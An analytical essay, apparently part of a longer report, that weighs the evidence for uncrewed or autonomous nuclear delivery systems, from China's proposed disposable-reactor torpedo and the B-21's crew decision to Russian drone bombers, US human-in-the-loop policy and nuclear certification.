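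### A reactor small enough for a torpedo tube

The proposal behind the "disposable reactor", *A Concept of Nuclear Reactor Power for Unmanned Undersea Vehicle* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2022), describes a power unit that would produce 100 kilowatts of electricity. It would be less than 533 millimetres wide, the diameter of a standard torpedo tube, at most 3 metres long, and weigh no more than 750 kilograms. A small water-cooled reactor would heat one side of a set of thermoelectric elements, and seawater would cool the other. The elements would turn this temperature difference directly into electricity, without a turbine.

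Such a system is simple but inefficient. Asia Times reported a heat output of 1.4 megawatts, so only about 7 per cent of the heat would become electricity.

The designers kept the system so light by allowing no mass for additional radiation shielding. Its parts add up to 743 kilograms, including 140 for the reactor, 237 for 5,031 thermoelectric elements and 50 in reserve. A vehicle with nobody aboard can do without the extra shielding, but a crew could not safely handle the reactor soon after it had run, which is one reason to discard it.

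Chen's *Chinese scientists plan 'disposable' nuclear reactor for long-range torpedo*, published in the *South China Morning Post* in July 2022, brought the idea to a wide audience. Chen reported that the torpedo would cruise at just over 30 knots for 200 hours, drop its reactor on the seabed, and then attack on battery power "with conventional weapons". At 30 knots, it would travel 6,000 nautical miles (about 11,000 kilometres) in 200 hours, which is consistent with the 10,000-kilometre range he reported.

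This cannot be a description of AJX002, because a drone at least twice as wide as a torpedo tube does not need a reactor designed to fit inside one. AJX002 also has about five times the surface area of an 8-metre torpedo, so it would need roughly five times the power to reach the same speed. The 100 kilowatts that might push the torpedo at 30 knots would push AJX002 at only 17 or 18 knots.

The claim of a nuclear warhead arose as news outlets retold the story. The Defense Post wrote that the torpedo could launch both conventional and nuclear strikes, but the same article quoted Guo as saying the vehicle could serve as "a conventional force like an attack nuclear submarine". Such submarines are nuclear-powered and normally carry conventional weapons. Three years later, Militarnyi's *China to Unveil Giant Sea Drone at Beijing Parade* gave the line as "either as a conventional combat unit or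 as a strike nuclear submarine". In that version, Guo's comparison became a choice between two roles, and Militarnyi applied it to the drone in the parade.

The best textual support for a nuclear role is a quotation in Asia Times, in which Guo lists "strategic strike" among the uses for small, fast, long-range underwater vehicles. The phrase can mean either a nuclear attack or a conventional attack on an important target. Chen's report and Guo's comparison with an attack submarine both favour the conventional reading.

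### Whether there is a programme behind the proposal

Guo's paper is a design study. Guo and colleagues call their scheme a concept and claim to have shown only "preliminarily" that it is feasible, by estimating the main nuclear, thermal and mechanical quantities. The journal lists Guo, the lead author, as an assistant researcher. According to Chen, Guo worked at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, and the journal's publisher was the country's biggest naval contractor. These connections make the paper more serious than an amateur proposal, but engineers at such institutes publish many designs that nobody builds.

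Several other groups have published on the same problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Reactor core design and analysis for a micronuclear power source*, designed a 2.4-megawatt core cooled by lithium heat pipes. Azeem, Zheng and Cao (2021), in *Reactor design of UPR-1*, proposed a lead-cooled reactor that could run at full power for ten years. Such a long-lived reactor would suit a drone meant to return, not one with a disposable engine.

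A review from Tsinghua University, *Research and latest progress of underwater micro-nano nuclear energy system*, lists a numbered grant for designing a heat-pipe reactor, which suggests some official funding. The review describes checking simulation software against KRUSTY, an American test reactor, and lists fuel, materials, manufacturing and control systems as key remaining difficulties. *Development of Lead-Based Reactor Marine Nuclear Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) still recommended that China speed up demonstration projects for marine reactors, with underwater drones among the possible users.

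China would not reveal a secret weapon in open journals, so the absence of one from these papers proves little. A comparison with Russia is more useful, because satellite images and shipyard work support Poseidon's early history, while nothing similar has become public for a Chinese nuclear-powered torpedo. The War Zone's *China's Nuclear Powered Super Long-Range Torpedo Concept Fits Concerning Pattern* notes that US State Department officials had warned that China aimed to develop one. Their warning is a reason to keep looking for a programme, but it does not show that China has built anything.

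### How much AJX002 decides

Underwater drones are out of contact with their operators for much of a mission, and the few radio links that work through seawater can be as slow as a few bits per second. The Washington Times (2023), reporting on an earlier Chinese drone, concluded that such vehicles must be completely autonomous, even in deciding whether to fire.

AJX002 would not have to decide whether to fire if it lays mines at coordinates chosen before departure. Naval News found only a small sonar in the nose for avoiding obstacles, and no sensor that could detect an enemy ship. A dome on the drone's back is probably an antenna that works only at the surface. Naval News therefore described the drone as a basic transport whose payload is "the intelligent weapon".

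On this reading, the mine selects the target after the drone has laid it and left. CGTN's phrase about identifying targets independently described the whole formation, and it fits the HSU100, which has side-mounted sonar, much better than AJX002. Army Recognition reports that Chinese commentators say AJX002 could distinguish friendly from hostile vessels and work in clusters with other drones. It could receive some of the identifying information from another vehicle, but no public test shows this.

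AJX002 is autonomous in a limited sense if it can steer around an obstacle without instructions. Longer missions would require much more autonomy. Yan, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs*, identify energy supply and autonomous control as major problems for large drones, which have limited ability to observe and communicate at sea.

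The reactor torpedo would need the most autonomy. BASIC, a British think tank, asked how operators could keep it on target if they could not communicate with it. According to BASIC, Guo envisaged swarms that would use AI to recognise ships in port. Such a weapon would be highly autonomous, but BASIC described it as conventionally armed and did not expect it to enter service soon.

### The combat drone, the cruise missile, the bomber and the glide vehicle

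Four other Chinese systems often appear in discussions of autonomous nuclear weapons. Saalman covers all four in her February 2026 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) survey of AI in "nuclear and nuclear-related" systems. She uses "nuclear-related" broadly, and includes uncrewed aircraft partly because they could watch, disrupt or attack another state's nuclear forces. Inclusion in the survey is therefore not evidence that a system carries a nuclear warhead.

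| System | Nuclear role | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-11, a stealth combat drone | None documented | Uncrewed; extent of autonomy not public |
| CJ-10, a subsonic cruise missile | Reported, but not firmly established | Possible use of AI, no detail |
| H-20, a planned stealth bomber | Plausible, not documented | Possible decision aids |
| Glide vehicle tested from orbit in 2021 | Inferred from the type of weapon | None documented |

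The GJ-11 would matter most if it had a nuclear role, because it is a reusable uncrewed aircraft. Saalman describes it as a test model in which AI "can enhance" stealth, autonomous operation and awareness of its surroundings, but she reports no test in which AI did so and mentions no nuclear weapon for the aircraft. China displayed the GJ-11 at the September 2025 parade too, but not in the nuclear formation.

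Saalman calls the CJ-10 missile dual-capable in her summary but "purportedly dual-capable" in the main text, where she cites the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American pressure group. The second wording is safer. Her statement that the missile "potentially" uses AI for manoeuvring and targeting is also conjecture.

The H-20 hardly belongs in this group. Saalman suggests it may have automated systems that combine sensor data and help with decisions, which implies that a crew would make those decisions. A nuclear role would be unsurprising, since the H-6N already has one, but Saalman does not document one for the H-20.

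The evidence that the glide vehicle has a nuclear purpose is stronger. In August 2021 China launched it on a fractional orbital bombardment system, and it then glided towards its target. Such a system uses a rocket to put a weapon briefly into low orbit and brings it down before it completes a circuit, so the weapon can approach from a direction that missile-warning radars do not face. Saalman calls the mission "ostensibly" nuclear, which is a reasonable inference from the system's cost and reach, although nobody can tell from a test flight which warhead China intends to fit.

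Saalman expects China to use AI to help glide vehicles manoeuvre and escape interceptors. Her example is work at a Chinese air force academy on predicting a glide vehicle's course, which is what a defender needs to do to intercept one. That work does not show that China has put such software aboard its own vehicles.

In her survey, Saalman cites the Pentagon's annual report on China, published in December 2025, as background on Chinese nuclear forces. Her entries on the GJ-11, CJ-10 and H-20 rely instead on advocacy and defence-news sources, which are weak evidence for claims about these systems' software.

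Evidence of autonomy is also thin for the nuclear weapons that China openly paraded. Saalman found that the JL-3 and its predecessor do not feature in Chinese discussions of AI. For the H-6N, which carries the JL-1, she suggests the same kind of decision aids as for the H-20, which would help the bomber's crew but would not make the missile autonomous.

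## The B-21 bomber and United States policy on uncrewed nuclear weapons

The B-21 Raider is a stealth bomber that Northrop Grumman is building for the US Air Force to carry nuclear and conventional weapons. It comes up in discussions of autonomous nuclear weapons because the Pentagon asked for a bomber that could fly with or without a crew. China's AJX002 is plainly uncrewed but its nuclear role is in doubt, whereas the Air Force openly describes the B-21 as a nuclear bomber but may never fly it without a crew.

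### Project Brass Ring and the DASH helicopter

In 1949 the Air Force began Project Brass Ring, a plan to keep crews away from hydrogen bomb explosions by turning B-47 jet bombers into drones that would carry the bomb. According to Rawnsley's *America Almost Had a Nuclear-Armed Drone Bomber ... in the 1950s*, which draws on declassified Air Force studies, planners expected a blast that could char wood 20 miles away and doubted that a crew could drop such a bomb and survive. They wanted an aircraft that could carry a 10,000-pound weapon 4,000 nautical miles and explode it within two miles of the target. They wanted it within two and a half years, which was too soon for any missile then in development.

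Engineers considered three ways of guiding the drone:

- A ground station would control a fully automated flight.
- A crew would take off, set the course and bail out over friendly territory. An automatic navigator that sighted on the stars would do the rest.
- A second B-47 would accompany the drone and steer it by radio.

At the target, the drone would either dive or automatically release its bomb and then destroy itself. Because it would not have returned, it was closer to a very large cruise missile than to a reusable bomber.

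The automatic navigators were behind schedule, and an enemy could have jammed the radio link. In June 1951 the Los Alamos laboratory told the Air Force to expect a bomb five times as heavy as planned. A B-47 fitted for remote control flew in May 1952 and made several promising test runs with its director aircraft over the following weeks. By then the project was becoming less necessary, because parachutes could slow a bomb's fall and the nuclear tests of 1952 persuaded scientists that a crewed bomber could escape in time. The projected cost had also doubled, to about $10 million. The Air Force cancelled Brass Ring on 1 April 1953, and one of its colonels dismissed it as an "operationally unfeasible, undependable and unproven" way of delivering the weapon.

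The US Navy got further with the QH-50 DASH, a drone helicopter for hunting submarines that went to sea on destroyers in January 1963. New sonars could detect submarines beyond the reach of a ship's own torpedoes, and DASH was supposed to carry a weapon out to them. Two officers operated it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weird Nukes of Yesteryear* (2010), adapted from a history by Norman Polmar and Robert Norris. One handled take-off and landing from a console beside the flight deck. The other, inside the ship, flew the helicopter to the target area by radar and released the weapon. DASH had no sensors of its own and could go only about 35 miles, the limit of the ship's radar.

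The planned nuclear weapon was the B57, a depth bomb of about five kilotons. Smithsonian Magazine names the same bomb, but the reference page *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH* lists a different, 10-kiloton depth charge as an option for the later QH-50D. The sources agree that the Navy wanted a nuclear version, but Polmar and Norris knew of no ship that had carried the drone's nuclear weapon. That was probably fortunate, since the Navy lost more than 400 of the roughly 740 drones it bought, partly because operators got so little practice.

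Polmar and Norris call DASH the only unmanned vehicle intended to carry a nuclear weapon, but they overlook Brass Ring. DASH may be the only reusable one that any navy or air force has put into service. An uncrewed B-21 with a nuclear weapon would therefore have a partial precedent, although DASH was remotely controlled and in no way autonomous. A person steered it throughout and chose when to release its weapon.

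### What "optionally manned" has meant

Robert Gates, then defence secretary, announced the new bomber in January 2011 and said it would have the option of being flown remotely. The formal programme kept this option. A heavily redacted 2015 report by the Pentagon's inspector general lists "capable of manned and unmanned operations" among the bomber's requirements. TWZ, a defence site formerly called The War Zone, obtained the report and quotes it in *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*.

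That phrase could mean that the finished aircraft must be able to fly without a crew, or that its design must leave room to add that ability later. The second reading fits better with what a source close to the programme told reporters shortly before the bomber's unveiling in 2022, that development was continuing "with the option of integrating" a pilotless capability. On either reading, the Pentagon asked for a bomber that could fly without a crew and carry nuclear weapons, but the B-21 could meet that requirement without ever doing both on the same flight.

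From the start, Air Force officers were unenthusiastic about combining uncrewed flight with nuclear weapons. The service's long-term plan for remotely piloted aircraft, dated February 2014, mentioned nuclear strike only briefly. Horowitz and colleagues quote a passage from it stating that the mission "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even then the Air Force might not consider uncrewed aircraft for it. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who ran the bomber force as head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said the service planned for the B-21 to have a crew. He said he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly because the bomber would have a nuclear mission.

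Lieutenant General James Kowalski, one of Rand's predecessors, had not heard a good argument that leaving out the pilot would make a bomber more effective at long-range strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nary a Binary Issue*. Rand preferred a crew in general, and especially for nuclear missions, but Kowalski's doubt about usefulness applies equally to conventional and nuclear missions.

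Horowitz and colleagues concluded from these statements that the Air Force was very unlikely to fly a B-21 remotely with nuclear weapons aboard. That conclusion is fair, but a general's preference does not bind his successors, and the 2014 plan left the question open in case somebody developed the safeguards.

Safeguarding an uncrewed bomber is difficult because nobody aboard could disable a weapon or cut power to a compromised system. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an enemy might get malicious software into the aircraft through its maintenance equipment, even if it flew with its radio links switched off. Switching off the links would also prevent anyone from recalling the bomber.

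### The 2026 decision on the crew

The current fact sheet, U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider*, still describes the bomber as "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations". This is weak evidence of what the Air Force plans now, because the text is old. It gives the mid-2020s as the date for entering service, which has slipped, and its description of the bomber's mission matches U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider Fact Sheet* (2022) word for word.

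More recent decisions have been about how many pilots the bomber should carry. In August 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, recommended a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who would manage the sensors and weapons. TWZ took this as a strong sign that the bomber was already highly automated, perhaps with an AI "co-pilot", because a single pilot would need help on a very long flight. This inference is plausible but indirect. Bussiere explained in his memo that the B-21's missions demanded a wide range of skills, including electronic warfare and replanning in the middle of a battle, but he did not say that software could replace the second pilot.

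The U.S. Air Force announced on 9 July 2026 that the B-21 "will officially operate with a two-pilot crew", like the B-2 before it (*Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*). It will retrain some weapon systems officers as pilots to keep their combat experience. The Air Force cited a careful analysis of the B-21's capabilities but released no further information about its criteria (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

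The announcement does not mention uncrewed flight, so it leaves open whether that option still exists. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*, thinks the aircraft's automation might someday allow it to fly without a crew. But the Air Force has just rejected flying it with one pilot, so it probably won't try flying it without any soon. General Stephen Davis, Bussiere's successor, said in January 2026 that the cabin would have a toilet, room for crew members to rest and somewhere to prepare food, which also suggests long-term plans for a crew.

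There is a reasonable case for flying some missions without a crew. TWZ says the Air Force would not have to plan a rescue for a crew shot down deep in enemy territory, where even the stealthiest aircraft had not survived. The Air Force could also move bombers between bases without taking pilots away from other duties. But losing an aircraft would expose its technology to the enemy whether or not anyone was aboard, and TWZ considers fully uncrewed operations still "very aspirational".

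The B-21 has not entered service, but it is much further along in development than the Russian and North Korean weapons, and far better documented. Two pre-production aircraft are flying from Edwards Air Force Base in California, the second since September 2025. By April 2026 one had refuelled in flight, according to the U.S. Air Force, and in June an operational test pilot flew the bomber for the first time. The first aircraft for a regular unit should reach Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027, and the Air Force plans to buy at least 100. It has not announced an uncrewed flight.

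### Software in the bomber and companions beside it

Very little is public about what the B-21's software can decide. Bomber crews normally follow a route planned to keep them away from known radars. TWZ speculates, based on work elsewhere, that an AI assistant could advise the crew on whether to attack, jam or avoid a new threat along the way. Since the early 2010s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has supported software that can share the work of flying helicopters and aeroplanes, but nothing public shows that the B-21 carries any of it.

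Even a very capable assistant would not make the B-21 an autonomous nuclear weapon as long as the pilots decided whether to follow its advice. They might defer to it too readily, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. But until they released a weapon, they could still turn back if the president changed his mind. As far as outsiders can tell, Poseidon, Burevestnik and Haeil offer no comparable chance to call off an attack.

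The Air Force has also considered sending uncrewed aircraft alongside its bombers, and at one point studied a combat drone about the size of the B-21. Flying's *Air Force Backs Off Pairing B-21 Bomber With Combat Drone* reports that the service dropped the idea because it was not cost-effective. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, explained that leaving the crew out of a large aircraft saves little money. His reasoning also counts against an uncrewed B-21, since a bomber built with a cockpit has already incurred most of the cost of carrying people.

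Smaller companion drones are making more progress, but they are meant to accompany fighters. The best known are the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that began weapons integration testing in February 2026. In August, Stars and Stripes (2026) described them as companions of the F-47, the Air Force's planned new fighter. TWZ suggests that a B-21 could eventually direct uncrewed aircraft too, and a drone that can follow a fighter could presumably be adapted to follow a bomber.

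Saalman makes the most direct connection to nuclear forces. She lists the XQ-58A drone and the X-62, a modified F-16 that AI software has flown with a safety pilot aboard, among systems that the United States could deploy "in tandem with and in support of nuclear platforms". That wording could cover a drone that jams radars or draws fire while a bomber gets through. It does not describe a drone carrying a nuclear weapon, and neither aircraft has a known nuclear role. If such aircraft accompany bombers on nuclear missions, their software could affect whether a bomber survives and perhaps how its crew understands an attack, but the weapon would stay in the crewed aircraft.

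### The nuclear cruise missiles

American nuclear cruise missiles are also uncrewed, and any comparison with Burevestnik has to include them. The AGM-86B, which B-52 bombers have carried since the early 1980s, navigates by measuring its own accelerations. To correct the drift, it uses radar to measure the height of the ground over selected stretches of the route and compares the profile with a stored map. Planners choose the route and target before launch.

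The AGM-181 Long-Range Standoff missile (LRSO) is due to replace the AGM-86B cruise missile from about 2030. According to TWZ, the Air Force will fit it to both the B-52 and the B-21, and photographs from late 2025 appear to show a test version under a B-52's wing. The Air Force has said little about the missile's guidance. It presumably has another way to navigate if an enemy jams satellite signals. It is not publicly known whether the missile could detect an unexpected radar and choose a route around it.

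The US Navy is developing a third missile, the nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM-N), for its submarines. The first Trump administration proposed it in 2018, and the Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022. Congress kept the program going and told the Navy to have the missile operational by 2034. The missile's guidance is not public either. Its predecessor, a nuclear Tomahawk that the Navy retired after 2010, navigated by matching terrain, like the AGM-86B.

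The AGM-86B is automated by the standard applied to Burevestnik, because it uses its sensors to stay on a planned path and no public evidence shows that it does anything else. An analyst who calls Burevestnik autonomous because it finds its own way for 15 hours would have to say the same of the AGM-86B, which the United States has deployed for more than 40 years. Burevestnik differs in its much longer flight and its nuclear reactor, a type of propulsion the United States gave up on when it cancelled Project Pluto. LRSO and SLCM-N may turn out to be more autonomous than either missile, but secrecy about their guidance is no better evidence of autonomy than Russian secrecy about Poseidon's guidance.

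Standoff missiles also weaken the case for an uncrewed bomber, because a B-21 crew could release an LRSO without entering the most heavily defended area. The bomber will also carry gravity bombs, which a crew would have to drop from much closer to the target.

### What the human-in-the-loop commitment covers

In 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" and "executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. These terms cover the warning and advice that reach the president and the steps that turn an order into a launch. The promise is a statement of policy, so a later president can change it without congressional approval.

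Officials have since repeated the principle mainly when discussing command systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to help people decide faster while leaving the decisions to them. Congress had already declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. A stricter 2023 bill would have denied funds to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress had not passed that bill when it adopted the milder declaration.

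The second Trump administration's position is less clear. Saalman notes that the administration published no official nuclear posture review in 2025 and that its AI plan of that year puts competitiveness ahead of regulation. She thinks American policy may be changing, but this is hard to judge without a new review. The 2022 wording therefore remains the fullest public statement of the commitment, although it comes from the previous administration.

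None of these texts specifies who must be aboard the aircraft. The 2022 commitment could not require a person to control a weapon all the way to its target, because every American ballistic missile would then violate it. Crews launch those missiles on the president's order, and nobody can steer or recall them afterwards. The commitment can therefore require human action only up to and including launch. For a bomber, the closest equivalent to launch is the release of its weapon, but it could also be the take-off of an aircraft that already has its orders.

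An uncrewed nuclear bomber might comply or not, depending on how the Air Force used it:

- Operators on the ground could fly the bomber and release its weapon after receiving the president's order. People would take all the critical actions, so the arrangement would comply.
- The president could order a strike, and a ground crew could then enter the target and send the bomber off with no further contact. It would resemble a slow missile. If the commitment permits missiles, it is hard to see why it would forbid this.
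- The bomber could patrol with instructions to attack if it lost contact with its headquarters. No person would be carrying out a presidential decision, and the president might not have made one. This would break the commitment, because it would amount to a small airborne version of Perimeter in its most automatic form.

A bomber sent to hunt for mobile missile launchers would be harder to classify. The president might approve the mission and leave the software to pick individual targets. Choosing what to destroy with a nuclear weapon looks like an action critical to executing the president's decision, but the 2022 text does not define "critical". A government that wanted such a bomber could argue that the president had already made the relevant decision by approving the mission.

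The B-21 has both conventional and nuclear roles, and its conventional missions need only meet the "human judgment" standard for weapons in general. Saalman warns that the gap between this standard and the stricter one for nuclear weapons could complicate matters for dual-capable platforms. For example, the Air Force could develop and test an uncrewed B-21 for conventional missions under the looser standard. The same airframe and much of the same software would then be available for nuclear missions, and an adversary watching the aircraft take off could not tell which standard applied.

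For now, the obstacle to an uncrewed nuclear B-21 is the Air Force's decision to fly it with two pilots. A future chief of staff could reverse that decision without breaking the 2022 commitment, as long as a person still ordered the strike and either released the weapon or dispatched the bomber.

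## Russia's uncrewed bomber plans and programmes in the other nuclear-armed states

Two Russian generals have predicted a strategic bomber with no crew, going further than their American counterparts. Russia also flies a heavy combat drone, the S-70 Okhotnik, and is developing a stealth bomber, the PAK DA, that one Russian academic has linked to uncrewed flight. None of this is a documented plan for a nuclear-armed drone, and the evidence from India, France, Pakistan, Britain and Israel is even weaker.

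### A Russian bomber for the 2040s

On 2 August 2012 Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, commander of Russia's long-range aviation, said that a "sixth-generation" pilotless strategic bomber could appear after 2040, perhaps by 2050. He did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks that the news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Russia could deploy unmanned bomber after 2040*, but Horowitz and colleagues describe the aircraft as a nuclear bomber. This inference is reasonable because Russia's current strategic bombers can carry nuclear cruise missiles. However, those bombers have also fired many conventional missiles at Ukraine, so calling the planned aircraft "strategic" does not establish that it would carry nuclear weapons.

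Zhikharev's successor, Sergey Kobylash, repeated the forecast to the newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets* in December 2019 and put the date at 2040, according to The National Interest's *By 2040, NATO Will Face Russia's Sixth-Generation, Unmanned Strategic Bomber* (2020). He did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons either. C4ISRNET's *Will Russia's nuclear-armed bombers in 2040 be drones* (2020) called the aircraft "aspirational".

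The schedule is another reason for doubt. In 2012 Russia expected the PAK DA, the bomber due to come first, in about 2025. By the time Kobylash spoke, that date had slipped to about 2027, yet he placed the uncrewed successor at the early end of Zhikharev's range. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at CNA, told C4ISRNET that Russia had no strike drone in service at the time. The best evidence for the uncrewed bomber is still the on-record statements of two commanders, seven years apart, that they wanted one.

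### An uncrewed mode for the PAK DA

The PAK DA is a subsonic flying wing from the Tupolev design bureau. Russia intends it to be dual-capable, according to *B-21 już zrzuca bomby, a Moskwa i Pekin nadal nie zbudowały bombowca* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, but it may not exist as a complete aircraft. The defence ministry signed the development contract in September 2009, and by November 2026 Russia had not shown a prototype. The B-21, by comparison, first flew about eight years after its contract.

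The claim that the PAK DA could fly without a crew comes from Vadim Kozulin, a professor at Russia's Academy of Military Science. He told the website Russia Beyond in April 2021 that engineers "now experiment with using it in unmanned mode", according to The EurAsian Times. No PAK DA had flown by then, so any experiments must have used simulations, ground equipment or a different aircraft. Kozulin didn't mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks, and he may have been describing an ability the designers were only exploring.

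The production contract, however, suggests that the PAK DA will have a crew. The newspaper *Izvestia* obtained a copy, and Air Recognition's *Batch PAK DA production to begin in 2027* reports that it specified a crew of four and twelve ejection seats, at a cost of 500 million roubles. That is four seats for each of the three prototypes in the contract. The head of Zvezda, which makes the seats, has since said that tests of them have begun, according to The EurAsian Times. The bomber could also have an uncrewed mode, but the order for seats is better evidence than a professor's remark.

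Air Recognition's *PAK DA demonstrator to be ready in 2023* reports that an aviation industry source told TASS that drones would assist the bomber in flight. Kozulin expected the PAK DA to control groups of drones. Both descriptions suggest a crewed bomber accompanied by uncrewed aircraft.

Russia is also developing longer-range missiles to make up for the missing bomber, according to a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, summarised in Defence24's *Russia isn't able to build a super bomber*. One of them, the Kh-BD, has a declared range of 6,500 kilometres, against about 3,500 for the existing Kh-101, so crews could prepare their aircraft deep inside Russia, at bases that NATO watches less closely. As with the B-21, a long-range missile weakens the case for sending an uncrewed bomber into defended airspace. The strongest evidence on whether the PAK DA will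 have a crew is still its ejection seats, which indicate that it will.

### The Okhotnik drone

Okhotnik ("hunter") is a jet-powered flying wing and is much closer to a usable weapon than either bomber. The defence ministry chose Sukhoi in 2011 to lead work on a heavy reconnaissance and attack drone, according to Army Recognition. In November 2018 a prototype taxied along a factory runway in "fully autonomous mode". Okhotnik first flew on 3 August 2019, for more than 20 minutes at about 2,000 feet.

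Taxiing without an operator shows only that software could steer the drone, accelerate and brake, not that the drone could respond to an air-defence radar or select a target.

Speculation about the S-70's payload usually starts with its internal weapon bays. A Russian military television channel filmed the drone but could not film inside the bays, according to The War Zone's *This Is Our Most Detailed Look At Russia's S-70*. It was unclear at the time what weapons the drone had carried in tests, though there were reports of a mock air-to-air missile. Air forces routinely hide the insides of stealth aircraft, so the lack of footage is not evidence of a nuclear weapon.

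Much better evidence came in October 2024, when a Russian fighter shot down an Okhotnik over eastern Ukraine, apparently because operators had lost control of the drone. Photographs of the wreckage showed the remains of a conventional glide bomb. The Okhotnik appears to have no documented nuclear role.

### What nuclear certification involves

If that Okhotnik had been carrying a nuclear weapon, the warhead would have fallen in Ukrainian-controlled territory. Nuclear certification exists partly to prevent such a loss. The need for it is the main reason a country can have both nuclear weapons and a large drone without having a nuclear-armed drone.

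The American process for certifying aircraft to carry nuclear weapons is the best documented. The United States already had a nuclear arsenal and decades of experience in arming aircraft with nuclear weapons when the F-35A fighter entered service in 2016, but it did not certify the F-35A to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb until October 2023, seven years later. That certification did not extend to the F-35B or the F-35C, even though they share much of the F-35A's design.

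A drone's advertised payload indicates only whether it can carry a nuclear weapon's weight. Engineers also have to check the weapon's dimensions and its effect on the aircraft's balance. They test whether heat, vibration or radio emissions from the aircraft could damage the weapon, and drop inert copies to make sure it separates cleanly. The aircraft also needs special wiring so that the crew can monitor and arm the weapon.

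The safety devices are harder to adapt to an uncrewed vehicle. American rules require measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident and to stop anyone from arming or releasing a weapon without a valid order. Modern American bombs therefore contain switches that block the firing circuit until two separate conditions are met. One switch responds only to a distinctive electrical signal that represents a deliberate human decision, and another closes only when the weapon senses the physical conditions of a real release.

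In a crewed aircraft, someone in the cockpit triggers the first signal. In a drone, it would have to come by radio or from the on-board computer. An enemy might jam or imitate a radio signal, and a signal generated by the computer would no longer prove that a person had made the decision. Designers could probably build safeguards for either case, but they would have to convince a certification authority that those safeguards work.

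People who handle nuclear weapons also need certification. The United States screens all of them, forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon, and inspects units before they take on a nuclear mission. An uncrewed aircraft would still need certified loaders, guards and maintenance staff. If people controlled it from the ground, their control station and its communications would need approval too.

Other states publish much less about their procedures, and they may accept more risk. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. A government in a desperate war could also skip some of the tests. The length of the American process makes an improvised nuclear drone unlikely, but not impossible.

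A drone that scattered radioactive material would avoid most of these steps. Horowitz and colleagues cite a report that North Korea might be considering one for use against South Korea. Such a drone would contaminate an area without a nuclear explosion, so reports of one are not evidence of a nuclear delivery system in the sense used here.

### India

India's best-known combat drone project is the Ghatak, a stealthy jet-powered aircraft from the government's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO). Saalman writes that "nuclear missions have not been defined" for India's combat drones, which leaves open a later nuclear role but is not evidence of a current one. Her source for the Ghatak is a defence news site, which described it in a March 2025 headline as a 13-ton aircraft still waiting for funding.

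At sea, the state-run shipbuilder Mazagon Dock is working on extra-large underwater drones and on smaller ones that could operate in swarms. DRDO is developing vehicles that could launch from a submarine and travel both underwater and through the air. Saalman's summary lists their uses as surveillance, decoy and strike, but her main text specifies "potential conventional strike". The main text is the better guide because the summary omits that qualification.

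The director of an Indian DRDO laboratory said in February 2025 that it was using AI to streamline production of several missile types, including the nuclear-capable Agni. Using AI in production does not enable the finished missile to make decisions in flight. Saalman judges that India's advances in military AI are "not strongly nuclear-related". For the drones, the most direct evidence of this is her finding that they have no defined nuclear mission.

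### France

In October 2024, France announced a stealth combat drone to accompany the F5 version of its Rafale fighter in the 2030s. It made the announcement at a ceremony marking 60 years of its nuclear air force, and the Rafale F5 will carry the ASN4G, a hypersonic nuclear missile due to enter service in about 2035. These links do not establish that the drone itself will carry nuclear weapons.

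Under the announced plan, the drone would support the Rafale. It could fly ahead to find, jam or attack air-defence radars, helping the fighter get close enough to launch. France might use the drone in a nuclear raid, and the raid might fail without it, but the crewed Rafale would carry the warhead. If the drone lost contact or crashed, France would lose an expensive aircraft but not a nuclear weapon. Tankers also make long nuclear missions possible, and they are not classed as nuclear delivery systems for doing so.

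France's planned escort drone could in principle be adapted to carry nuclear weapons later. It will draw on nEUROn, a European demonstrator whose bays were designed for two bombs of about 250 kilograms each. France's current air-launched nuclear missile weighs more than 800 kilograms, but the new drone will be larger than nEUROn, so the missile's planned successor, the ASN4G, might still fit. The best evidence against a nuclear role is that Dassault, which builds both the drone and the Rafale, describes the drone as complementary to the Rafale and says that it will keep a human in the loop.

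### Pakistan, Britain and Israel

There appears to be no credible public claim that Pakistan, Britain or Israel has or is developing a nuclear-armed drone. This absence is stronger evidence against a programme in some of these states than in others, because their governments disclose very different amounts about their nuclear forces.

Pakistan builds armed drones and has bought others from China and Turkey. Most are slow, propeller-driven aircraft that Indian air defences could attack for much of their flight. Pakistan also has less need for a nuclear drone because it already has the Babur, a cruise missile that it has tested repeatedly and says can carry a nuclear warhead. The Babur is Pakistan's best-documented uncrewed nuclear system of this kind, and no public evidence suggests that it is more autonomous than other cruise missiles.

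All of Britain's own nuclear warheads are for Trident missiles on crewed submarines. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy twelve F-35As and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied pilots would drop American bombs. The Royal Navy is also testing *Excalibur*, a 12-metre experimental underwater drone with no announced nuclear role. Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bomb in 1998. The strongest evidence against a British nuclear drone is that the remaining warheads are all for Trident, so a drone would need a new or heavily modified one.

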